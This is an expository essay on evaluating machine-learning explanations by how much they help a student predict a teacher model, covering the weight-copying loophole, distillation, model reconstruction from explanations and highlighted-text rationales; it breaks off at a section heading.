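# Limiting machine explanations to forms people can read, and what is lost compared with full access to the model

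## Explanations as messages from a teacher model to a student

Explainability research looks for ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced its output. For example, a classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, might label film reviews as positive or negative. When it labels one review negative, the reader sees the text with the words "poorly acted" highlighted. The highlight is the explanation, a claim that these two words contributed more to the label than the rest of the review did. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) ask what purpose such a highlight serves. They propose that an explanation should help someone else predict the model's outputs, and that researchers can measure how much it helps.

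### What a highlight claims

The classifier takes in the review as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns them into numbers. What it does with those numbers depends on its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network; training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's performance. Together, the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, determine everything the model computes. But the weights don't include reasons for the model's outputs, so anyone who wants to know why it classified this review as negative needs another tool.

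That tool is often an attribution method, a procedure that scores each token of the input by its importance to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, sorts these methods into families. Some delete or mask a token and record how far the output moves. Others compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that stand for a token. LIME fits a small, simple model to the large model's behaviour around a single input and takes the importance scores from the simple one. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, work out what a token adds to many different combinations of the other tokens. There are also methods that use attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token counts when a language model combines information across a text. (The model computes these afresh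 for every input, so they are not weights in the sense above.)

A simple way to turn scores into a highlight is to rank the tokens and mark the top few percent. With a 10% cut-off, a 200-token review gets 20 marked tokens, some scattered and some in unbroken runs called spans. Many papers call this highlight a rationale.

Researchers offer all these methods as measures of importance, but the results differ widely. Pruthi and colleagues took the top 10% of tokens from seven attribution methods on a sentiment task and measured the overlap between each pair. A random selection would share 10% with any of them. LIME shared only 11% with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each input with a neutral reference input. The closest pair, integrated gradients and layer conductance, shared 49%, and no other pair shared more than 30%. For the same negative review, one method might mark "poorly acted" while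 another marks mostly different words, and the reader can't tell from the explanations alone which to believe.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that people tend to confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The highlighted words "poorly acted" are highly plausible, because a person who thought the review negative would point to the same words. The classifier may still have relied on something else, such as the name of an actor who mostly appears in bad films, and studying the highlights more closely would not settle this. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.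 In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

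### Scoring an explanation by what a student learns

Pruthi and colleagues (2022) avoid this difficulty by treating explanation as communication from a teacher to a student. The teacher is the model whose decisions need explaining, and the student is a person or another model that tries to predict those decisions. If the teacher's message contains information about how the teacher decides, a student who receives it should get better at predicting the teacher.

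The test runs like this. Write f_T(x) for the teacher's decision on an input x. The teacher labels n examples, and the student gets each example paired with the teacher's label. From these the student learns a predictor, f_S. A second student of the same kind learns from the same examples and labels, except that each now comes with an explanation, such as a highlight. Then both students face new inputs. Neither gets explanations at this stage: the framework supplies them in training and withholds them at test time. Each student's score is its simulation accuracy:

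A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when student and teacher give the same answer and 0 when they differ. E takes the average over the test inputs, so A is just the share of new inputs on which the student matches the teacher. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two scores:

gain = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without them)

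The student learns from the teacher's labels, and the test compares its predictions with those labels. Neither step uses the correct answers, so if the teacher mistakes a sarcastic review for praise, a good student makes the same mistake.

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate the scheme with university admissions. A committee, the teacher, decides who gets into a graduate programme, and a future applicant, the student, would very much like to know how. The applicant can study old files and their outcomes, to which the committee may or may not have added its reasons. (The example assumes that each decision depends on the file alone and not on who else applied that year.)

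An example with invented numbers shows how the score behaves. Suppose the committee admits exactly those candidates who have high grades and a letter from someone who supervised their research. An applicant reads 30 old files that include the committee's decisions but not its reasons. Eighteen of the candidates had high grades, and 12 of those got in. The applicant can't tell why the other six were rejected, because the files differ in many ways, from the essays to the home universities, and settles for the rule that candidates with high grades get in. The applicant then predicts the decisions on 100 new files. Sixty of these candidates have high grades, and 40 of them also have the research letter. The applicant predicts 60 admissions, of which 40 are right, and 40 rejections, all of them right. That makes 80 correct predictions out of 100, so A = 0.80.

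A second applicant reads the same 30 files, each with a note in which the committee names what decided the case. This applicant learns the importance of the research letters, misjudges four new files where it is unclear whether the letter's author supervised any research, and scores 0.96. The notes therefore add 0.16 to the score. If the committee's only note on each rejected file had been that it received far too many applications, the second applicant would have learned nothing extra and the gain would have been zero. A note that repeats the decision also adds nothing, since the applicant already has the decision.

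Whether a gain of 0.16 is large depends on where the first applicant started. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to recent language models' explanations of their own answers and divide the gain by the largest gain possible. Here that gives 0.16 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.80, which means the notes removed four fifths of the errors.

The comparison with an untutored student matters because students rarely start from ignorance. In Pruthi and colleagues' film-review experiments, the teacher was right about 93.5% of the reviews, so a student who knew nothing about the teacher but judged every review correctly would match it 93.5% of the time. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with language models as students, even though they chose test inputs so that the model under study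 was right on half of them. A student who always gave the true answer would score 0.5, but students that saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score that high, a student has to share at least 40% of the model's errors, and these students had seen none of its decisions. Adding explanations changed their predictions only a little. Poché and colleagues suspect that the students were mostly solving the task themselves, though they do not claim that the explanations went unused.

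The gain also depends on what the student already knows, since a well-informed student may learn little from an explanation that would help another a lot. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend averaging over several kinds of student and several values of n.

It is less clear whether a positive gain shows that an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues use prediction as a working test of faithfulness, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg are warier of inferring faithfulness from usefulness, and a variation on the film review example suggests why. Suppose somebody highlights the words that a human critic would find telling, without consulting the classifier. A student that learns from those highlights may become a better judge of reviews, and because the classifier is usually right, the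 student will then match it more often. The gain would be real even if the highlights described nothing inside the classifier. The score is best read as a measure of how useful an explanation is for prediction, which can be evidence of faithfulness but is not the same thing.

### Earlier versions of the test

This approach relies on simulatability, the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses a stricter definition, under which a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. This definition doesn't involve a separate explanation, so the model itself has to be small enough to work through. Lipton, who later co-wrote the paper with Pruthi, points out that this excludes many models usually considered readable. A deep decision tree or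 an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes less demanding tests, in which a person has to answer correctly about the model's behavior but doesn't have to follow its calculation. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one.

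Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a controlled experiment on whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. The change between the two rounds is the kind of gain that Pruthi and colleagues compute, and Hase and Bansal had already kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs. They also balanced the inputs by whether the model was right, so that participants could not do well by guessing the true label. In their counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output on an edited input. Mayne and colleagues and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) both use this version. Pruthi and colleagues mainly changed the student, using a machine that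 can train on thousands of explained examples, while a human volunteer can study only a few dozen.

Research that treats explanation as communication draws on different sources. Pruthi and colleagues credit Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) with the idea that people explain their decisions so that others can anticipate the next ones. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) draws instead on the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver succeed or fail together. In the paper's set-up, an explainer looks at a classifier's decision and composes a message, and a layperson (a human or a simple model) tries to recover the decision from it. The communication success rate is the share of cases in which the layperson's answer matches the classifier's.

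This closely resembles simulation accuracy, but the layperson has the message during the test and, when the task is to classify a text, does not see the full text. Pruthi and colleagues' student sees the whole review during the test but gets no message about it.

Treviso and Martins also had to specify a message space, the set of all messages that the explainer may send. Theirs contained only unordered collections of words from the input. The choice of message space matters more when the explainer is optimised. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) compare a good explanation to scaffolding, the support a schoolteacher adds to help pupils learn. They train the explainer according to how well the student predicts the teacher afterwards. An explainer trained this way will tend towards whatever the message space permits, and theirs permits only importance scores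 spread over the parts of the input.

The formula for the gain does not limit which messages the teacher may send. Any message that brings the student closer to the teacher increases the gain, even a copy of the teacher's own weights. The gain can therefore separate good explanations from bad ones only after someone decides which messages to allow.

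## Handing over the model's weights as an explanation

Suppose the explanation given to the student is a file containing all of the film-review classifier's weights. A student network with the same architecture loads the file and becomes a copy of the classifier. It then gives the classifier's answer to every review, so its simulation accuracy is 1. Withholding explanations at test time makes no difference, because the student already has the weights. Pruthi and colleagues call this an apparent "bug" in their framework.

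In one of their experiments, both teacher and student were BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights. After learning from 2,000 labelled reviews without explanations, the student matched the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews. The best highlights raised that to 95.2%, a gain of 2.6 points. Handing over the weights would raise it to 100%, a gain of 7.4 points, which no explanation could exceed. But a person who opened the file of weights would see only a long list of decimal numbers.

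The objection rests on three premises:

1. An explanation is worth the simulation accuracy it adds.
2. The weights let a machine student match the teacher perfectly.
3. The weights of a large network give a person no usable understanding.

Together they imply that the most valuable explanation is one that teaches people nothing, so a machine student's score alone isn't enough to judge explanations meant for people.

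### Testing the premises

Judging an explanation by simulation accuracy makes sense if the aim is to predict the model, but people also want explanations for other reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify what a system should do. Safety is one of their examples, because no one can list, and therefore test, every scenario in which a complex system might fail. A perfect copy of the teacher helps little with this because it reproduces a failure only when someone supplies the input that triggers it.

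Seeing a model's weights can help people predict its output and still make them worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's coefficients, the numbers by which it multiplies each feature of the apartment. People who saw a model with two coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. But in the first experiment, people who saw coefficients were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced odd apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The likely reason is information overload, since the difference essentially disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the odd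 apartments.

The claim about machine students is almost true by construction, but Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) noticed an exception in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* Two networks with identical weights can still disagree if they use batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal numbers with running averages from training. Those averages aren't weights, so a complete message has to include them.

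Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run small models by hand, and analysed the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried. Each participant received a model and an input and had to work out whether the model would output yes or no, so guessing would give 50%. They got 77% right with decision trees, 64% with logistic regression (a weighted sum with a cut-off) and 60% with neural networks that had only three units in a hidden layer. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network. When the researchers changed the input slightly and asked for the new output, accuracy on the networks fell to 54%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

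Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations, although only the neural networks in their study were that large, so the difficulty may not be due to size alone. BERT-base performs billions of operations on a single review. It is therefore safe to assume that people can't understand the model just by reading its weights, but that assumption is less safe for someone with the software to run and probe them.

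### Restricting the format or changing the student

Pruthi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to limit explanations to forms that people can understand, such as spans of the input document. This format restriction relies on existing opinion about which formats people understand. The second is to use a varied set of students, including some whose architecture differs from the teacher's. One of their students is a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text token by token in both directions. It can't copy BERT's weights because it has no place to put them.

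But weights are also a program, so a student that can't load them into its own network may still be able to run them. It can then use them to label as many new reviews as it can find, and learn from those labels. Training one model on another's outputs is called knowledge distillation.

The extra labels would help a lot. Without any explanations, the BiLSTM student matched the teacher on 71.1% of new reviews after 4,000 labelled examples and on 85.1% after 8,000. Doubling the labels added 14 points, while the best highlights added 8.4 points at 4,000 examples. A student that has the weights can keep adding labels until it runs out of reviews. It also gets the probability the teacher computes for each category. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that students that learned from such probabilities needed roughly a third of the data to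 perform as well as students that learned from the true labels.

Even so, distillation rarely produces an exact copy. Stanton and colleagues gave teacher and student the same architecture and measured how often they agreed on new inputs. With small networks that recognise handwritten digits, agreement passed 99%. On a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, it stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images, and on film reviews it was about 86%. Students of a different, independently trained teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well, so some of this agreement did not depend on which teacher the student learned from. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation similarly improves the performance of student language models, but their agreement with the teacher remains low.

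Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to training, which fails to find the right weights even when the student could represent them. In one test, they started the student from a blend of the teacher's weights and random numbers. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, the student still imitated the teacher poorly after training, but at 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the training images. So a rule against exact copies would be easy to evade, at least when the student has the teacher's architecture, because a damaged copy of the weights can do almost as well after some training on the teacher's outputs.

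A student whose architecture differs from the model's is therefore no longer guaranteed a perfect score, but it still scores much higher with the weights than with highlights. If the student may keep the weights and run them during the test, it scores 1 regardless of its architecture.

None of this could happen in the actual experiments, because each explanation is a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each token in the review, and the students' training procedures accept explanations only in this format. When a BERT-base student learns from a BERT-base teacher, their architectures match, so the format alone prevents the student from copying the teacher's weights.

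### When the weights are a good explanation

Pruthi and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model's weights are a complete explanation, and that providing them is reasonable for simpler models, such as a linear model with a few parameters. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) had already argued that revealing every operation and parameter of a network always explains it completely, but that it is difficult to make an explanation both complete and interpretable. The paper recommends judging an explanation method along the whole range from simple to complete, because judging it at only one point hides the trade-off.

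One of the models that Slack and colleagues showed to participants is a good example of a simple model. It has five inputs, a to e, and computes

total = 0.2a − 0.09b − 0.26c + 0d − 0.21e + 0.02

It answers yes if the total is zero or more. These numbers are the weights. A reader can tell from them, without running the model, that input d never matters, that raising a pushes the answer towards yes, and that each unit of c counts for more than a unit of any other input. A person could also memorise the formula and use it in a test where the explanation is no longer shown.

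How many weights a person can use depends on who is reading and how hard they try. The 64% for logistic regression came from models with two to five inputs, and Slack and colleagues think that some participants never understood the task. In the apartment experiments, people who saw eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including people who saw none, though an analyst with a spreadsheet would have no trouble with eight.

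### Trees, smaller copies and free questions

Pruthi and colleagues call weight-copying a trivial solution but don't define "trivial". The five-term score rules out defining an explanation as trivial whenever it consists of the complete model. Perhaps an explanation is trivial if it is too big. We can test this idea with a decision tree of 10,000 nodes. The reader starts at the top, answers a question about the input at each node and follows the matching branch until reaching a decision. If the tree is evenly balanced, that takes about 13 questions. By Slack and colleagues' count, a path of 5 questions takes 17 operations and a path of 10 takes 32, so 13 would take 41, well under the 100 or so at which people struggle. A patient person can therefore predict any single decision with the tree on paper, although nobody could remember more than a small part of it.

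Size is a poor guide to readability for other reasons too. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites earlier studies in which people sometimes found larger models easier to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an accurate account of a circuit, a part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, can still be too large to follow, and it treats legibility as a requirement separate from faithfulness.

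Looking for perfect scores doesn't reliably catch trivial explanations either. Suppose a teacher with a hundred million weights hands over a distilled copy of itself with ten million. The copy sometimes disagrees with the original, so the student scores below 1, but the copy's weights are no more readable than the original's. A distilled copy can also be a small decision tree, which people can read, and researchers have trained trees to imitate networks since the 1990s. But a small tree may match the network poorly because, as *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) observes, nothing in ordinary training pushes a network towards behaviour that a simple model could reproduce.

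Unlimited access to the teacher's answers is an unusual case because it involves no message. If students may ask questions during the test, they can ask for each answer and score 1. If they may ask only beforehand, a machine student can collect unlimited labels, while a person can experiment. Someone who changes "poorly acted" to "well acted" and sees the label flip learns that this wording can affect the classifier's answer. Pruthi and colleagues suggest studies in which people test their guesses about a model on inputs they choose.

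### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

These cases each concern a single message or permission. A student can also combine thousands of explanations, and for some formats the combination is equivalent to the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved this for gradients in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). A gradient, which several attribution methods use, has one number for each input feature, measuring how sensitive the model's output is to that feature.

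For a linear model, one gradient explanation is enough to recover the weights. In the five-term score, the total rises by 0.2 for every unit of a, falls by 0.09 for every unit of b, and so on, whatever the input. The gradient at any input is therefore the list of weights, and you can then work out the constant, 0.02, from a single output.

Milli and colleagues' main theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of h units, of the form

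f(x) = w₁·max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h·max(A_h·x, 0)

Here x is the list of input features, A₁ is the list of weights leading into the first unit, and w₁ is the weight leading out of it. Each unit is either on and adds to the output, or off and adds nothing. The gradient stays the same as long as the same units stay on. When one unit switches on or off, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's contribution to the gradient, up to a plus or minus sign.

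For example, take f(x) = 3·max(x₁, 0) + 2·max(x₂, 0). At the input (1, −1), only the first unit is on and the gradient is (3, 0). At (1, 1), both are on and the gradient is (3, 2). The difference, (0, 2), is the second unit's contribution. The algorithm picks a random line through input space, finds each point where the gradient jumps by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and records the change in gradient. It then works out the signs by solving a set of linear equations. With high probability, the resulting network computes the same function as the original.

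The number of gradients a student needs grows roughly as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on the number of input features, d. A student that sees only the model's outputs needs at least on the order of d × h of them, which is 78,400 for a network with 100 hidden units that reads 784-pixel images. The proof assumes that no unit's incoming weights are a combination of the other units' weights, and Milli and colleagues left open whether it extends to deeper networks.

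In practice, attackers can use explanations to copy deeper networks, but the copies are inexact and sometimes take millions of queries. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies that use explanations to attack a model or the data behind it, 13 of them on copying the model. In Milli and colleagues' experiments with a small image network, 10 gradients were enough to build a copy that recognised 95% of handwritten digits, while the same result took 1,000 labels. A later attack on a larger image classifier still needed 2.5 million queries that returned gradients to reach 81% accuracy, compared with 20 million for a method that saw only predictions.

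Counterfactual explanations can also reveal a model. They show the nearest input that would have changed the decision, as when a bank tells an applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) uses them to rebuild decision trees and forests exactly. Its algorithm first requests a counterfactual for the point in the middle of the input space. If the nearest input with a different label differs only in its second feature, which drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the tree must split that feature at 0.4. The algorithm divides the space there and repeats the procedure in each part until every part has only one label.

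The worst case can still require many queries, with a bound on the order of 10,000 for 40 thresholds spread evenly over four features. Linear models can also be extracted using counterfactuals, and *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) finds that the number of queries depends on how the explainer measures distance and on how robust the counterfactuals are.

Coarser explanations reveal less about a model. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses scores from LIME and Shapley methods to choose which inputs to try next. The attack closely copied a small medical model with 100 queries but failed on images, where a single pixel's score means very little. A highlight is even coarser because it leaves out the sign and size of every score.

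These results show a weakness in any rule that judges explanations one at a time. A person can read a single counterfactual or the gradient of a small model. But a machine student can combine enough of these explanations to copy the teacher, while a person given the same set may learn very little.

### A definition that depends on the reader

In each of these cases, the answer is trivial because a machine can do much more with it than a person can. This suggests a definition. Let E be everything the student receives from the teacher, taken together. Suppose a particular reader has fixed limits on time, memory and calculation, and may not consult the teacher or a machine running a copy of it during the test. Then E is trivial for that reader if it greatly improves a machine student's simulation accuracy but leaves the reader's accuracy about the same.

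On this definition, the weights of BERT-base are trivial for everyone, while the five-term score is trivial only for someone who can't do the arithmetic. The large tree is useful to a reader who can keep it during the test, but close to trivial for one who must work from memory. A small tree that imitates the teacher well is not trivial, though a smaller network is. Access to the teacher's answers is worth as much as the reader learned from the questions they had time to ask. The definition applies to a collection of gradients or counterfactuals as a whole, so splitting the weights into many small messages doesn't make them less trivial.

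How the definition applies depends on the reader and on the limits chosen for time and calculation. If those limits allowed a computer that runs the weights, the weights would no longer count as trivial, even though the reader would understand no more than before. The definition therefore has to exclude machines that run a copy of the model, while still allowing a pocket calculator. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly ties interpretability to a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and treats the release of the code and parameters as a separate matter.

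Only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation is trivial, which is a practical drawback because machine students were supposed to make such experiments unnecessary. The experiments also need to be large. When Pruthi and colleagues tried their test on 30 crowdworkers, they found no statistically significant difference between real highlights and random ones, so the trial could not establish that highlights pass it. Researchers who instead restrict the format of explanations skip this experiment and assume that people can use what the format allows.

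## Highlighted text as a format people can read

In Pruthi and colleagues' sentiment experiments, the only permitted explanation is a highlight. For a text of n tokens, a highlight is a list of n digits, e = (e₁, …, e_n), where e_j is 1 if the j-th token is highlighted and 0 otherwise.

### From importance scores to marked words

Researchers usually turn an attribution method's scores into a highlight by marking the top k% of tokens. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, compare this rule with another that marks a single span of the same length, choosing the one with the highest total score. Here are both rules applied to a ten-token sentence, with invented scores and k set to 30%:

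| Token | Score | Top three tokens | Best span of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| fine | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| but | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| poorly | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| acted | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |

The span reads as a phrase, but it uses a mark on "is" and leaves out "fine", which has the second-highest score. When Jain and colleagues trained classifiers on only the marked text, scattered tokens worked slightly better than spans. Some datasets mark whole sentences instead, which here would mean marking all ten tokens.

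The choice of k, the number of tokens highlighted, also affects the results. Two random highlights that each cover half of a text will share about half their tokens, so a high k makes attribution methods look more alike than they are. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns of this and adds that a low k leaves out tokens that matter. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) proposes setting k separately for each text by highlighting the tokens whose scores stand out from their neighbours'. This tends to pick out isolated words, whereas people often group words into phrases.

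A fixed k is especially awkward when there is nothing to mark. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) examined a set of Wikipedia comments in which people had highlighted personal attacks. The highlights covered 35% of the text in comments labelled as attacks and less than 5% in the others, where a top-10% rule would still mark a tenth of each comment.

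### From annotators to benchmarks

Highlights of this kind began as a way for people to teach machines. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) used them to help a classifier learn more from each labelled film review. One of the three researchers read 1,800 reviews, knowing whether each recommended its film, and highlighted the words and phrases that would persuade someone to see it or stay away. Under the guidelines, the annotator had to highlight enough passages to give "convincing support" but not every relevant one, and averaged between eight and nine per review. For each passage, the researchers made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. Accuracy on new reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

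Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a model to produce highlights itself. One network selects words from the text and a second makes its prediction from those words alone. The two train together without seeing any human highlights. They learn to predict accurately while keeping down a penalty on the selection:

Ω(z) = λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

Here z is the highlight, with z_t equal to 1 if the network selects word t. The first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts the places where a selection starts or stops. The two λs set the penalty on each count. The second term favours phrases, because twenty separate words in the middle of a text produce 40 starts and stops, while one span of twenty words produces two.

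Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that people had tagged as describing it, compared with 81% for a model that selected words by attention. On readability, they wrote, "We will assume that a short selection is interpretable". *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) describes a later system that lets the researcher set what share of the text to select.

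In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned highlights into a benchmark, a shared test for comparing methods. It combines seven datasets with human highlights, on tasks from judging film reviews to reading reports of clinical trials. In most of the datasets, people marked whole sentences. To turn a method's scores into a highlight, DeYoung and colleagues mark the highest-scoring tokens, as many as people marked on average in that dataset.

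That average varies a lot. In the six datasets that Carton and colleagues studied, people marked from 11% of the text in full film reviews to 35% in short snippets from reviews. Pruthi and colleagues' 10% is therefore close to the human figure for full reviews. But Jain and colleagues give 31% for their version of the same collection, probably because DeYoung and colleagues had asked new annotators to mark all the evidence in part of it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that some researchers took "short" to mean about as long as a human highlight, and argues that this fits the format to what readers expect of a person. A highlight of that length doesn't show that the model relied on that many words.

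*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) still calls top-k selection standard practice and sets k to the average length of human highlights, which is 3 tokens for sentences from film reviews and 9 for hateful or offensive posts. The paper also trains a small network to turn BERT's attention patterns into highlights that match human ones, using only examples that BERT classified correctly. A highlight made this way is partly a prediction of what a person would mark, although it looks the same as one that measures the model's sensitivity to each word.

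Language models can also write highlights. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) describes prompting a model to copy out a passage with the supporting spans marked or blacked out. Sun sorts current highlights into three types, which score single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans. Single-token highlights are the most common. Sun sees recent research moving from highlights towards free-text explanations.

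### Reasons to think highlights are readable

Highlights are easier to read than a list of decimal numbers because they mark words the reader already knows. (Models like BERT split some words into pieces, so a highlight can cover only part of a word unless someone rejoins the pieces.) But a reader who understands the words may still misunderstand the highlighting. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers sentences in which the colour of each word indicated its importance to a model, and asked them how important a particular word was. The colours were random, so the answers should have depended on colour alone, but they also depended on features such as capitalisation and word length, with short words getting lower ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced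 both effects with Wikipedia texts.

A highlight of zeros and ones has no shades of colour to misjudge, so some of this distortion may disappear. Schuff and colleagues argue that readers would still have to guess what the marks are for. A highlight on "poorly acted" looks the same whether the phrase summarises everything that mattered or is only one influential piece of evidence. The rest of the review had little influence on the label in the first case, but may have mattered a good deal in the second.

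Highlights are also short, which makes them quick to read, but they may not make sense. Jain and colleagues asked people to rate how easy extracts from film reviews were to read, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scattered words chosen at random scored 2.07, spans chosen at random scored 3.80, and passages marked by people scored 3.82. Random spans carry no information about a classifier, so their high score shows only that unbroken text is easier to read.

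Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, add that isolated words can mislead. "Good" means something else after "not", so the reader needs the surrounding words to check whether it is negated. This objection is strongest when people see only the extract, as in Jain and colleagues' study. A reader who sees the highlights in the whole review can check the context, but is then back to reading 200 tokens.

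It is easy to check a highlight against the text, since "poorly acted" either appears in the review or doesn't. A written explanation, by contrast, may refer to something that isn't there. But finding the words in the review doesn't establish that the classifier used them. DeYoung and colleagues offer two tests that come closer. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted part:

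comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose the classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative. If its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If it is 90% confident when it sees only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. A good highlight scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Both tests require running the classifier, so a reader can't do them by eye. They also use texts with words removed, which are unlike those the classifier trained on, and Pruthi and colleagues consider the tests less than ideal for this reason.

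The last reason is that people make highlights themselves, such as when they underline a book or mark up a contract. This familiarity may lead readers to expect more from a highlight than it offers, because people don't agree much on what to mark. Zaidan and colleagues compared four annotators, who marked averages of 5 to 11 passages per review. Depending on the pair, between 40% and 80% of one annotator's passages overlapped with one the other marked. In four cases, one annotator marked a passage to support a positive verdict and another marked part of it to support a negative one. One of these passages began, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

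Human highlights can also be poor evidence for a model. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, the task is to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human highlight leaves out the album's title, and the model's confidence in its answer drops sharply when it is given only the highlighted words. In five of the six datasets, human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than for at least one much simpler model. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, requires highlights to be sufficient, and by that standard some human highlights are faulty.

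People can read highlighted words, and spans are easier to read than scattered tokens. It is less certain that people can use the highlights to predict what the model will do next.

### Readability, fair comparison and blocking the weights

Pruthi and colleagues' format restriction keeps explanations readable. It also makes the comparison between attribution methods fair, because each may mark only 10% of the tokens and none can score higher just by marking more. Finally, it prevents the teacher model from sending its weights.

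A format can do one of these jobs without doing the others. Twenty random tokens stay within the 10% limit but are hard to read as text, while a two-page essay about the classifier is easy to read but far exceeds it. Comparisons between formats also often lack a common limit. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, explanations built from important tokens average 10 words and those built from important sentences average 36 or 37, so any difference in how well they work could come from length as well as form.

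Within a single format, the exact limit seems to matter less. Pruthi and colleagues repeated their comparison with k at 5, 10, 20 and 40%, and each time attention gave the most useful highlights and integrated gradients came second. Giving students the full list of attention scores instead of the top 10% improved simulation accuracy by 0.9 points with 500 examples and by 0.1 points with 2,000. At least for attention on this task, students lost little by seeing highlights instead of scores.

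### How many bits a highlight can carry

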